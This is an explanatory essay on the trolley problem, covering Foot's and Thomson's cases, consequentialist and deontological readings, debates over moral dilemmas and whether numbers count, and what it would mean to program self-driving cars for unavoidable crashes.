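# The trolley problem and the programming of self-driving cars for unavoidable crashes

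## The trolley cases and two ways of judging an act

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when it is permissible to kill one person to save several others. It is named after a set of imagined cases, most of them about a runaway rail vehicle, in which the choice is always between one death and five, but the way of saving the five changes. Most people approve of the killing in some cases and condemn it in others, and philosophers have argued for more than half a century about what could justify the difference. Since about 2015 the cases have also come up in debates about self-driving cars, because a car's software may one day have to choose a path when every available path would hurt someone.

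The English philosopher Philippa Foot devised the first of the standard cases. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Philosophers now call this case Driver. It takes up only a few lines of the paper, because Foot's real subject was abortion, which Parliament legalised in most of the United Kingdom that year. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, writes that one question that interested her was whether a doctor might take the life of a foetus as a side effect of saving the mother. Foot compared the tram driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases weigh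 one life against five, yet she thought we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at the judge.

Others had imagined such choices earlier. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp gave University of Wisconsin students a questionnaire about a railway switchman whose own child was the one person at risk. But the modern discussion grew out of Foot's tram case, largely through the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She changed the tram to a trolley and named the problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976).

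Thomson's best-known addition is Switch. A trolley whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Thomson's 1976 version, the person at the controls was a passenger; she introduced the bystander in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). According to Lillehammer, in a 2023 essay collection also titled *The Trolley Problem*, this change removed any doubt about whether the person choosing had helped to set the trolley in motion.

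Footbridge also dates from 1976. It has no side track, and the person who must choose is standing on a bridge over the line next to a very heavy man. Only something very heavy will stop the trolley before it reaches the five people, and the man is the only thing heavy enough within reach, so saving them means pushing him off the bridge to his death.

The last case, Transplant, began as an aside in Foot's paper, where she asked why we do not feel justified in killing people to get "spare parts" for patients. Thomson added the surgeon, who in her 1985 version has five patients: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he says no. The surgeon can still cut him up and save all five.

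Everyone Thomson asked said that the driver may turn the trolley, that the surgeon may not operate, and that nobody may push the man off the bridge. For Switch, she relied mainly on her own feeling that the bystander may act, and she admitted that some people are less comfortable with the bystander than with the driver. Her poll was informal, but researchers who later questioned far larger groups found the same broad split, with a minority dissenting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) likewise reports that most people think it permissible, and perhaps mandatory, to turn the trolley, while condemnation is universal in Transplant and nearly universal in Footbridge.

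The phrase "perhaps mandatory" reflects a disagreement among the people Thomson asked. Some thought the driver must turn the trolley, while others thought he may turn it but would do no wrong by leaving it alone.

### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good or bad its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the alternatives. Nearly everyone agrees that outcomes matter, but consequentialists hold that nothing else bears directly on whether an act is right, not even the kind of act it is, what happened beforehand, or what the agent promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that breaking a promise can still be wrong on this view, but only because of its future effects on people.

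The best-known form of consequentialism is utilitarianism, whose classic defenders were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. They held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater surplus of good over bad, added up over everyone, than any other act open to the agent, and that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly inaccurate. Suppose an act gives nine people one unit of happiness each but takes twenty from a tenth. It benefits the greater number but lowers the total by eleven, so a utilitarian would reject it if the alternative were doing nothing. Other consequentialists also compare outcomes but add knowledge, friendship or freedom to the list of good things.

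If each death is equally bad and nothing else important follows from the choice, one death is better than five in Driver, Switch, Footbridge and Transplant. A consequentialist who accepts those assumptions therefore has to approve of the surgeon as well as the bystander. These verdicts match most people's judgments about the two steering cases, Driver and Switch, but contradict their judgments about Footbridge and Transplant.

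Deontology, from the Greek word for duty, is the view that some acts are wrong because of what they are, even when they would bring about the better outcome. A limit on what one may do to a person, even to prevent greater harm to others, is called a constraint. Deontologists of the familiar kind hold that the constraint against killing forbids each of us to kill an innocent person, even to prevent five such killings. They do not treat these killings simply as very bad events to be kept to a minimum.

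A famous source of the idea is the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only", in the translation that Thomson quotes. The word "only" matters here too. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home but does not wrong the driver, who has agreed to the trip and is paid for it. The surgeon in Transplant uses the young man's body to save other people after the young man has refused. The man on the footbridge is in much the same position, because the trolley would not stop without his body. In Switch, by contrast, the five would survive just as well if the side track were empty, so the bystander arguably does not use the one person at all.

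Kant's readers disagree about whether his theory supports the ordinary verdicts, though it appears to. Paul Guyer, a leading interpreter, has argued that respect for humanity requires throwing the switch, since one should preserve as many human beings as one can. Mahon (2021), in *Murderer At The Switch*, replies that Kant's theory forbids throwing it, and notes that Thomson herself later came to think that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Deontologists, and even Kantians, may therefore reach different verdicts on Switch.

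Deontology allows outcomes to count, though people often assume it doesn't. Foot describes a scarce drug that can either save one patient, who needs the whole supply, or save five others who need a fifth of it each. She has no doubt that the five should get it. No constraint forbids giving medicine to five people, so the choice can depend on how many would be saved. Many deontologists go further and let outcomes override a constraint once enough is at stake. A "threshold" deontologist might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand. A well-known weakness of this position is that nobody has a good explanation of why the threshold should lie at one number of lives rather than another. Kant took the opposite view and endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Critics sometimes write as if such absolutism were the only version of deontology.

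Deontology can require action. The common belief that it always requires keeping still comes from cases like Footbridge and Transplant, where the person who respects the constraint stands by while five people die. But parents have a duty to feed their children, and Foot remarks that a man can murder his child by starvation as well as by poison. In Driver she concludes that the man at the controls *must* steer towards the one, because he will injure somebody whatever he does and should do the least injury he can. Consequentialists, for their part, do not favour intervening for its own sake, and would tell the bystander to leave the switch alone if the trolley were already heading for the one person and the five were on the side track.

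### What it would mean to code an answer

Foot's driver decides what to do after the brakes have failed. A self-driving car may have nobody at the controls, and the engineers who built its software finished their work long before the car encountered the people in front of it.

The software repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distances with pulses of laser light) supply raw readings. The sensing software uses them to estimate what is around the car, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead, a parked van and a kerb, along with the position and speed of each. Some of these estimates will be wrong. Prediction software then works out where everything that moves may go over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possibilities with a probability for each. For example, it may predict that the cyclist will most likely ride straight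 on but may swing out around the van.

The next part of the software, the planner, chooses the car's path and speed. It typically generates many candidate paths and scores each one with a cost function, a formula that adds penalties for things like passing too close to the cyclist, crossing a solid line, braking hard or arriving late. The planner picks the path with the lowest score. The car follows that path for a fraction of a second, and then the cycle repeats with fresh readings. Some developers now train one large neural network to turn camera images more or less directly into a path. Engineers then influence the choice through the training data and the way they score the network's output, and there may be no single formula that determines it.

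In a crash dilemma, the car cannot avoid all harm, and its available movements put different people at risk. For example, a lorry might shed its load too close ahead for the car to brake in time, with a motorcyclist to the left and a pedestrian on the pavement to the right. The software gives every possible path a very high penalty, but it still selects the path with the lowest penalty, breaking a tie if necessary. The car will take that path even if nobody at the company ever considered the trolley problem.

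A coded answer to the trolley problem would be a deliberate rule, fixed before the event, that selects one movement for every crash dilemma. "Take the path with the lowest expected harm" and "brake in your own lane and never swerve" are both rules of this kind, whether or not they are good ones. Expected harm means each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up over everyone affected. "Spare the child" does not qualify as such a rule, because it selects no movement when there are two children on different paths or no children at all.

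Moral philosophers do not normally have to choose a single action for every case. Thomson thought in 1985 that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley but does not have to. That is a good moral verdict, but it permits two actions, and an engineer has to program a car to take one. Thomson mentions that another philosopher, John Taurek, might tell the driver to toss a coin, but even then the engineer would have to specify when to toss it and what to do with the result.

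Philosophers connected trolley cases to programmed vehicles well before newspapers did. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces the connection to 1996, when Frances Kamm imagined a driverless ambulance whose makers had to program it in advance either always to put speed first for its dying patients, even if that meant running into pedestrians, or never to do so. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might be among the first machines to face trolley cases.

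The comparison reached the wider public around 2015. By then, experimental cars were driving on ordinary roads and had been in about twenty minor crashes, mostly because human drivers had bumped into them. Patrick Lin wrote that year that the trolley problem might now occur in the real world. Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, a group of psychologists and behavioural economists, pointed to the "striking resemblance" between unavoidable crashes and the trolley cases, and began asking ordinary people what the cars should do. They argued that the answers mattered in practice because people may refuse to use a car whose behaviour in a crash they find unacceptable, and many lives depend on their willingness if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers.

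Newspapers covered the subject at once, and the *Washington Post* ran the headline "Driverless Cars Are Colliding with the Creepy Trolley Problem". Bonnefon's group later built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw cartoon-like pictures of crashes and chose, for example, whether a car should kill three grandfathers or four toddlers. These pictures resemble the philosophers' cases less than the headlines suggested. Foot and Thomson kept the possible victims as alike as they could and varied how the one person comes to die, whereas the website's visitors mostly chose between different sorts of victim.

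## What the trolley problem asks, and whether it was meant to be solved

People use the name "trolley problem" for three questions. The practical question is whether the bystander in Switch should turn the trolley. The explanatory question is which principle would account for people approving of the killing in Switch and condemning it in Footbridge. The question of justification is whether we should accept that principle. A person can answer one without being able to answer the others. Foot, for example, had no doubt that the tram driver should steer towards the one man, but she thought the principles behind such verdicts were not easy to see.

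In newspaper stories about self-driving cars, "the trolley problem" nearly always means the practical question, while philosophers usually mean one of the other two. Nyholm, for instance, uses the name for the questions the cases raise rather than for any particular trolley case. Philosophers have also changed which cases they compare. In 1976 Thomson asked why the driver may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate. In 1985 she replaced the driver with the bystander, whose permission to act she found especially puzzling, and invited anyone more puzzled by the surgeon to speak of "The Transplant Problem" instead. She later regretted giving two problems one name, though she thought it had done no real harm. Frances Kamm states the problem without a trolley, asking why we may sometimes kill one person to save more people if we do it in some ways but not in others. Kamm (2024) compares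 the inquiry to a detective's, since it may matter both who does the killing and how.

Explaining the verdicts is a different task from justifying them. Suppose psychologists discovered that people approve of the sacrifice whenever the one person has red hair. That would explain the verdicts, but nobody would conclude that red-haired people have a weaker claim to life. We would probably stop trusting the verdicts. Harvard University's *Case Study 2* (2007), a course handout, leaves this worry aside and has students look for the moral difference on the assumption that our intuitions are correct. Kamm relies on case verdicts more heavily than most philosophers do, but even she thinks that once we have a principle that fits them, we must examine it on its own to see whether it expresses a plausible value or a plausible idea of how people stand to one another.

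### Six propositions that cannot all be true

The philosopher Peter Königs sets the puzzle out as a paradox, meaning a piece of reasoning that looks sound at every step but ends in a contradiction. It has six propositions:

1. In some cases, such as Switch, it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save several.
2. In other cases, such as Footbridge, it is impermissible.
3. So the two groups of cases differ in whether the sacrifice is permissible. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
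4. The two groups do not differ in any way that matters morally.
5. If they do not differ in any way that matters morally, they cannot differ in whether the sacrifice is permissible.
6. So the two groups do not differ in whether the sacrifice is permissible. (This follows from 4 and 5.)

Propositions 3 and 6 contradict each other. Both follow from the other four, so at least one of those four must be false. Proposition 4 is tempting because the cases look alike. In each, five strangers live, one stranger dies, and nobody on the tracks or the bridge is to blame for the danger.

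Most philosophers who have tried to solve the problem reject proposition 4. They look for a morally relevant difference between Switch and Footbridge, such as that the bystander in Switch only foresees a death, while the person who pushes the man in Footbridge intends one. Foot had done the same with her own pair of cases, the driver and the judge.

Consequentialists who count five deaths as worse than one reject proposition 2 and accept that pushing the man is permissible. The psychologist Joshua Greene also wants us to set aside our verdict on Footbridge, but he bases his argument on experiments on how people reach it.

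Rejecting proposition 1 means holding that the bystander may not turn the switch, a view Thomson came to accept in *Turning the Trolley* (2008). According to Kamm, a moral distinction between killing and letting die may then be enough to eliminate the problem. The bystander, the surgeon and the person on the footbridge would each kill one person when they could have let five die, whereas the driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. Thomson still needs a moral difference between Driver and Footbridge, so she continues to reject proposition 4 for that pair of cases.

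Königs distrusts people's verdicts on both sides, so he gives up proposition 3, which rests on them. Hardly anyone rejects proposition 5, because that would mean one act could be right and another wrong even if they were alike in every morally relevant way.

On this account, a philosopher could solve the trolley problem by showing that one of the verdicts was mistaken, without finding the principle behind them. Philosophers who define the problem as a search for the morally relevant difference rule out that solution.

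### What Foot and Thomson wanted from the cases

Foot was interested in the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used in arguments about abortion. In their view, a surgeon was allowed to remove a pregnant woman's womb to save her life, because the death of the foetus was a foreseen side effect, but was not allowed to save a woman in labour by crushing the child's skull. Foot wanted to judge the doctrine without having to settle whether a foetus has the same rights as an adult, so she looked for parallel cases involving only people who had already been born.

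The driver and the judge were one such pair, and double effect explains why we judge them differently. The driver foresees that the man on the track will die but does not need him to, whereas the judge's plan fails unless the innocent man dies. Foot had once found arguments like this conclusive. By 1967 she thought another distinction, between injuring people and failing to help them, explained the same verdicts, so she needed a case in which the two distinctions led to different verdicts. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas whose fumes will kill a sixth, whom the staff cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. She concluded that the distinction between intending and foreseeing plays "only a quite subsidiary role" in what we say about her examples.

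Foot used the tram case as evidence in this argument, taking the answer to it as obvious and using that answer to test a doctrine. She also said that she was not arguing for any general conclusion, such as that we may never injure one person in order to help others. Philosophy Talk's *Philippa Foot*, a web page for a radio programme on her work, notes that her aim of illuminating the debates on abortion and euthanasia now "often gets lost in the mix".

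Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, has argued that the trolley problem is "not for solving, it's for teaching". She thinks a thought experiment is valuable because it brings out people's leanings and contradictions. A solution for human beings, in her view, would be a set of rules that covered endless detail and had something like worldwide approval. A car would instead need a calculation that scored the alternative disasters and looked up an action in a decision tree, which she calls "a mechanical proxy for ethics". She does not think surveys can supply the answer, because averaging thousands of opinions only describes what people currently believe.

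LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, also argues that researchers who use trolley-style cases to validate a machine's decisions misapply the thought experiments because they misunderstand what moral dilemmas are for. To check a program against a test case, an engineer has to know the right output beforehand, and philosophers still disagree about the right output for these cases.

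Hill also appeals to a warning that Thomson gave in 1976. Thomson observed that many people start from the thesis that killing is worse than letting die and draw conclusions from it about abortion, euthanasia and the distribution of scarce medical resources. She warned that the thesis "cannot be used in any simple, mechanical way" to reach such conclusions, and that we have to look at the cases individually. One of her reasons was the case of a passenger who can turn the trolley. She thought he may turn it, even though he would be killing one person when he could have let five die.

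Hill takes "individually" to mean that nobody can know all the variables in advance or match every contingency with the right action. That goes beyond what Thomson said. A thesis can be too crude to settle the cases even if a better one would settle them, and Thomson went on to look for a better one because she meant to solve the problem. In her 1985 paper, she described "kill" and "let die" as "too blunt to be useful tools for the solving of this problem" and proposed to examine more closely how each agent does the killing and the saving.

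### Hard questions and genuine dilemmas

Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more strictly than in everyday speech, where it can mean any painful choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* (2014), a person faces a moral dilemma when morality requires each of two actions and she can do either but not both. Whatever she does is therefore wrong, and she seems "condemned to moral failure". *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* adds the condition that she got into the situation through no fault of her own, which excludes people who promise the same car to two buyers.

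Many hard choices are not genuine dilemmas. A choice can have a right answer that nobody can discover, and *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes such cases from genuine dilemmas. Two duties can also conflict when one plainly matters more. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who goes out of his mind and then asks for it back. The man should break his promise to return it, and most readers don't find the decision difficult.

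There are also choices in which every option is acceptable. Elizabeth Anscombe, Foot's colleague at Oxford, described one in a reply that appeared directly after Foot's paper. Foot would give her scarce drug to the five patients and not to the one, and Anscombe felt "a curious disagreement". She thought the doctor wrongs nobody either way. If the doctor gives the whole supply to the one patient, she argued, none of the five can complain that it was owed to him, and the drug has not gone to waste.

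In *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique* (2021), Kevin Ladd argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that nobody conceived it as one. In his view, the real philosophical questions are whether our moral judgments are coherent, whether they can be true or false, and how to analyse an action. He thinks the press and the philosophers who run surveys have neglected all three.

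The usual verdicts support Ladd on the definition. Foot's driver has two duties that he cannot both fulfil, but if Foot is right that he must steer towards the one man, he does nothing wrong by doing so. The bystander in Thomson's 1985 version has two permissible options. In Footbridge and Transplant, most people think the only permissible option is to leave the man alone, even though the result is terrible. A crash dilemma need not be a moral dilemma either, because a car that cannot avoid all harm may still have one path that is clearly better than the rest.

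Philosophers disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not allow them. The Encyclopedia.com article *Moral Dilemmas* gives a short argument for that assumption. The argument starts from a case in which Anna ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both.

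- If she ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do both A and B. (Philosophers call this agglomeration.)
- If she ought to do both, then she can do both, because "ought" implies "can".
- But she cannot do both, so the supposition contradicts itself.

People who believe in genuine dilemmas reply by giving up agglomeration, or the principle that "ought" implies "can", or both of them.

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a consistent moral code can still produce genuine dilemmas. According to PhilArchive's summary, she counts a set of principles as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them. She illustrates this with a game in which two players each turn up a card, black beats red, and high beats low. If a red ace meets a black two, the two rules give different winners, but they are consistent because the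 cards could fall in such a way that the rules never clash. A moral code can likewise be consistent and still leave somebody in our world with no innocent option. An engineer could run into the same problem with two sensible driving rules, such as "never mount the pavement" and "never hit a pedestrian".

### The regret that remains

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. If I believe that a train leaves at noon and learn that it leaves at one, my old belief disappears. If I want both to go to a party and to sleep, I may choose the party and still want to sleep. Williams thought that moral conflicts are often like conflicts between desires in this way. A person who had to break one of two obligations may be convinced that she acted for the best and still regret the one she broke. Philosophers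 call what is left over the moral residue or remainder.

Some take this as evidence that genuine dilemmas exist. As *Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) presents the argument, guilt is appropriate only if the person ought to have acted differently, and in some difficult choices guilt is appropriate whatever the person does. It would follow that in those choices she ought to have acted differently whatever she did.

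The weak point is the word "guilt", because deep regret can be fitting even when a person has broken no obligation. Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel much worse than a witness would, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off, but he has done nothing wrong. The bystander who turns the trolley might feel the same way, and might owe something to the dead man's family, even if turning it was right.

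Marcus made the stronger claim that the agent in a dilemma is guilty whatever he does. Patricia Greenspan finds this implausible for a doctor who has two patients in equal need and can save only one. She thinks it fits a case like that of the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A doctor at Auschwitz tells her to choose which of her two children will live, and will send both to their deaths if she refuses. The trolley cases seem closer to the situation of the doctor with two patients than to the mother's, though people could reasonably disagree.

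### Asking how the situation arose

Allen Wood, a leading Kant scholar, rejects the choice that the trolley cases offer. Nyholm quotes his view that in many of them it is "simply indeterminate" which choice the person at the controls ought to make. Wood thinks the only real moral issue is how anyone let the situation arise. He follows the novelist Dorothy Allison, who responded in a 2001 lecture to a similar puzzle about a single lifeboat that can reach either five people or one. Allison refused to form an opinion and thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

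Marcus would have agreed that the question is important. She thought a moral code that can produce dilemmas should also contain a second-order principle, a rule about the other rules, that people should avoid situations where their obligations conflict. For a tram company that means maintaining the brakes, and for a self-driving car it means slowing down before its view is blocked.

Wood's view is harder to accept as an answer to the practical question. If there were no determinate answer to what Foot's driver should do, we would not expect everyone Thomson asked to agree that he may turn the trolley. Wood's position fits better with their disagreement about whether he must. An inquiry into the brakes may identify who is to blame for the danger to the five people, but even if it is necessary, it comes too late to help the person at the switch decide what to do.

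### When a machine has to do something

Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, gave the strongest reply to Hill and Wood in a French newspaper article, *Voitures autonomes* (Bonnefon, 2017). He accepts that people may decline to choose while the tram is only a thought experiment, but argues that we must choose once self-driving cars are on the roads. He also writes that many philosophers think no choice in the tram case is morally blameless, which is hard to reconcile with how readily Foot and Thomson approved of the driver's turning.

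He is right about the practical question. If a company refuses to write a rule for crash dilemmas, the car's planning software will still pick a path, using penalties that the engineers chose for other reasons, such as keeping passengers comfortable or staying in lane. The outcome is probably worse than a deliberate rule would produce, because nobody thought about it.

Hill concedes most of this. She writes that if a marketable car really needs such a decision, some software design group will make it with help from lawyers and actuaries. She denies only that the result will solve the trolley problem. Both can be correct, because Bonnefon is talking about what the car will do, and Hill about whether anyone will have found and justified a principle for doing it.

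Hill's claim that the problem is not meant to be solved is less convincing as a description of what philosophers have done with it. Many besides Thomson have tried to solve it, and some are still trying. In the 2023 essay collection edited by Lillehammer, William FitzPatrick argues that Thomson should not have changed her mind about the bystander, and that reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces can meet her original challenge. Kamm defends a different solution in the same book.

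Even if Hill were right that nobody designed the cases to have a solution, they could still have one. An inventor's purpose is poor evidence of whether a problem can be solved. Zeno of Elea devised his paradoxes to discredit the idea of motion, but mathematicians later found a standard answer to several of them in the theory of infinite series. Greek geometers seriously tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only ruler and compass, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that it is impossible.

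The long record of failed solutions is better evidence. Peter Baumann observed in 2022 that no proposed solution had convinced a significant majority of those who write on the subject. That could mean that no sound principle fits the verdicts, or only that the right one is complicated. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, suggests that people who have to decide in the meantime can treat the absence of genuine dilemmas as a working assumption and keep looking for a resolution without having proved that there is one. The obvious place to start is the simplest principle, that only the outcome counts.

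## Judging acts by their outcomes

The consequentialist case for saving the five is short enough to set out in full:

1. Every person's life counts equally.
2. So, other things being equal, five deaths are a worse outcome than one.
3. A person ought to bring about the least bad outcome she can.
4. So a person who must choose between one death and five ought to choose the one death.

Nothing in the argument mentions how the one person comes to die.

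Real choices are uncertain, so many consequentialists rank acts by expected value. To find it, you take every outcome an act might have, multiply its probability by its value, and add up the results:

EV(act) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first possible outcome if the person does the act, and v₁ is how good or bad that outcome would be. The right act is the one with the highest total.

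If only deaths matter, each death counts as −1, and everyone knows what will happen, then turning the trolley in Switch scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5. Pushing the man in Footbridge and operating in Transplant also score −1, compared with −5 for doing nothing. The ranking is the same in all three cases because the score doesn't depend on how the person is killed.

Probabilities can change the ranking. If the heavy man has only a probability p of stopping the trolley, pushing him scores −1 − 5(1 − p), which is better than the −5 for not pushing only when p is above one in five. Below that, a consequentialist can refuse to push him. But she would have to say the same about an operation with the same odds, so probability doesn't separate the cases either.

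Some consequentialists think that actual outcomes decide whether an act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. On this view, Alice acted wrongly, though nobody should blame her. Judging the act by its expected value avoids this odd result, because a fatal crash was very unlikely when she bought the ticket.

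### Do deaths add up?

Few people in this debate deny that lives count equally, but Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that this does not make five deaths worse than one. He discusses Foot's choice between giving a scarce drug to one patient and sharing it among five. Foot would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

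Taurek asks us to imagine that the one patient, David, is a friend of ours who owns the drug, and that we try to persuade him to give it to the five, who are strangers to him. We tell him that his death would be very bad but that their five deaths would be far worse. David can ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each stranger's death is worse for that stranger, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek compares this to headaches, since many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one because together they are worth more to him. But a person's death matters to him chiefly because of what that person loses, and none of the five loses more because four others die too.

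Taurek also argues that if David may keep the drug for himself, then a stranger who owns it may give it to David. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David is only permitted to save *himself*. Most of us think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a third party, who would lose nothing either way, may save the man's arm and let the stranger die.

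Parfit thinks Taurek already understands the sums of suffering that he claims not to understand. A person might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total. If fifty people each had one of those headaches, the total suffering would be about the same, although nobody would feel all of it. Parfit concludes by appealing to equality, writing that "more count for more" because each person counts for one.

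That last step needs another premise. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) compares Parfit's view to majority rule and Taurek's to a rule that requires unanimity, so that no group, however large, can outvote a single opponent. Both rules treat voters as equals, since the result would stay the same if two voters swapped ballots. Getting from equality to counting requires the further premise that an extra person on one side breaks a tie, which Taurek can reject.

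But Taurek's position has awkward results, one of which Muñoz describes in an earlier paper, *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (2022). For Taurek, saving Ann is as good as saving Bob, and saving Bob is as good as saving both Ann and Cal. It should follow that saving Ann is as good as saving both Ann and Cal, yet saving both is plainly better.

Zach Barnett's *Save the Five* (2024) offers what may be the best argument against Taurek, because it doesn't rely on adding up losses. Six strangers are numbered one to six, and somebody has rolled a die. The person whose number came up is on a small island and the other five are on a bigger one, but the rescuers don't know the result and have one ship. Barnett splits their decision into six. For each person, they can choose "save her if her number came up", which gives her a one in six chance, or "save her if it didn't", which gives her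 five in six. It seems wrong to give anybody the worse chance when the better one makes nobody else worse off. And choosing the better chance for all six means sending the ship to the bigger island.

A follower of Taurek can answer that the duty to save the five ends once the rescuers know who is where. Barnett asks what they would have to know. A name or a photograph seems too trivial to cancel such a duty. Detailed knowledge of everyone's life might cancel it, but then Taurek's view would no longer cover strangers, the people he designed it for. Barnett's conclusion is about whom to rescue, so a person can accept it and still deny that we may kill someone to get the better result.

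### What is wrong with sacrificing one person for others?

Utilitarians have often treated a choice for society as if it were a choice within one life. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, so it may seem just as sensible for a society to accept losses for some members in return for larger gains for others. John Rawls rejected this comparison in *Justice as Fairness*, the first chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that it fuses many people into one, and so utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

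Robert Nozick pressed the same objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When we go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. But a society has no life of its own, so whoever sacrifices one person for others, Nozick wrote, "uses him and benefits the others". He concluded that rights are "side constraints" on the pursuit of any goal. A goal of minimizing rights violations would not be enough, because it would still allow Foot's judge to frame an innocent man whenever this prevented a greater number of murders.

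The objection explains why the surgeon's arithmetic seems beside the point to the young man in Transplant, who gets nothing in return for his life. It also allows us to count lives in Foot's drug case, where nobody has to be sacrificed. As a solution to the trolley problem, though, it rules out too much. The man on the side track in Switch also loses his only life for the sake of others, so the bystander seems to do wrong as well, unless Nozick can explain why turning a trolley towards a man does not count as sacrificing him. Consequentialists can add that the five are separate persons too, each with only one life.

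Bernard Williams argued against the claim that we ought always to bring about the least bad outcome. In *A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973), a traveller called Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indigenous people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

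If deaths are all that matter, Jim is choosing between one death and twenty. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, but he objected to how easy the decision looks to a utilitarian. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divides his complaint into two parts. The first is that utilitarians hold Jim responsible for deaths he fails to prevent as well as for deaths he causes, even when another man does the shooting. The second is that a person who reasons as utilitarians recommend cannot keep his integrity, because he has to set aside the commitments that make him who he is whenever other people's actions change which act has the best outcome.

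MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggests a reply to the first part. A consequentialist could say that Jim's refusal is as wrong as Pedro's act, but that Jim is less to blame because his motives are less bad. This explains why we feel differently about the two men. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks that Pedro's shooting twenty people is a worse act than Jim's refusing to shoot one.

### Attempts to keep the ordinary verdict on Transplant

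Some consequentialists accept that the surgeon should operate in the case as philosophers describe it. They argue that our reactions developed for normal situations and that we shouldn't trust them in a case so unlike any real hospital. Joshua Greene later supported this argument with psychological experiments. Other consequentialists try to show that their theory supports most people's view that the surgeon shouldn't operate.

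Their simplest argument is that if patients learned a check-up could end in their being killed for their organs, many would stay away from doctors, and some would die of treatable diseases. The operation saves four lives on balance, so if its discovery would eventually lead to a thousand deaths, a one in 250 chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain. A transplant needs a large team, so no real surgeon could be confident of keeping it secret.

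A critic can escape this argument simply by stipulating that nobody will ever find out and that the surgeon knows this. The totals go back to −1 and −5, and most people still condemn the operation. Williams thought arguments about setting a bad example were similarly limited. As Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* explains, hardly anyone else will be in Jim's position, so his choice sets no real precedent.

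A consequentialist can instead change what she counts, and say that one killing is worse than five deaths that are not killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how critics respond by redesigning the case. They suppose that the five need organs because somebody tried to murder each of them. If they die there will be five killings, and if the surgeon operates there will be only one. The consequentialist might then let values depend on who is acting, so that from the surgeon's point of view a killing by her is worse than several by other people. Critics then suppose that the surgeon herself wounded the five, so she will have killed five people if she does nothing. People are less sure what to think of this version, but those who still condemn the operation need another explanation.

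Another difficulty is that the bystander in Switch would also kill one person to prevent five deaths that are not killings, so if killing is bad enough to rule out the operation, it is bad enough to rule out turning the trolley.

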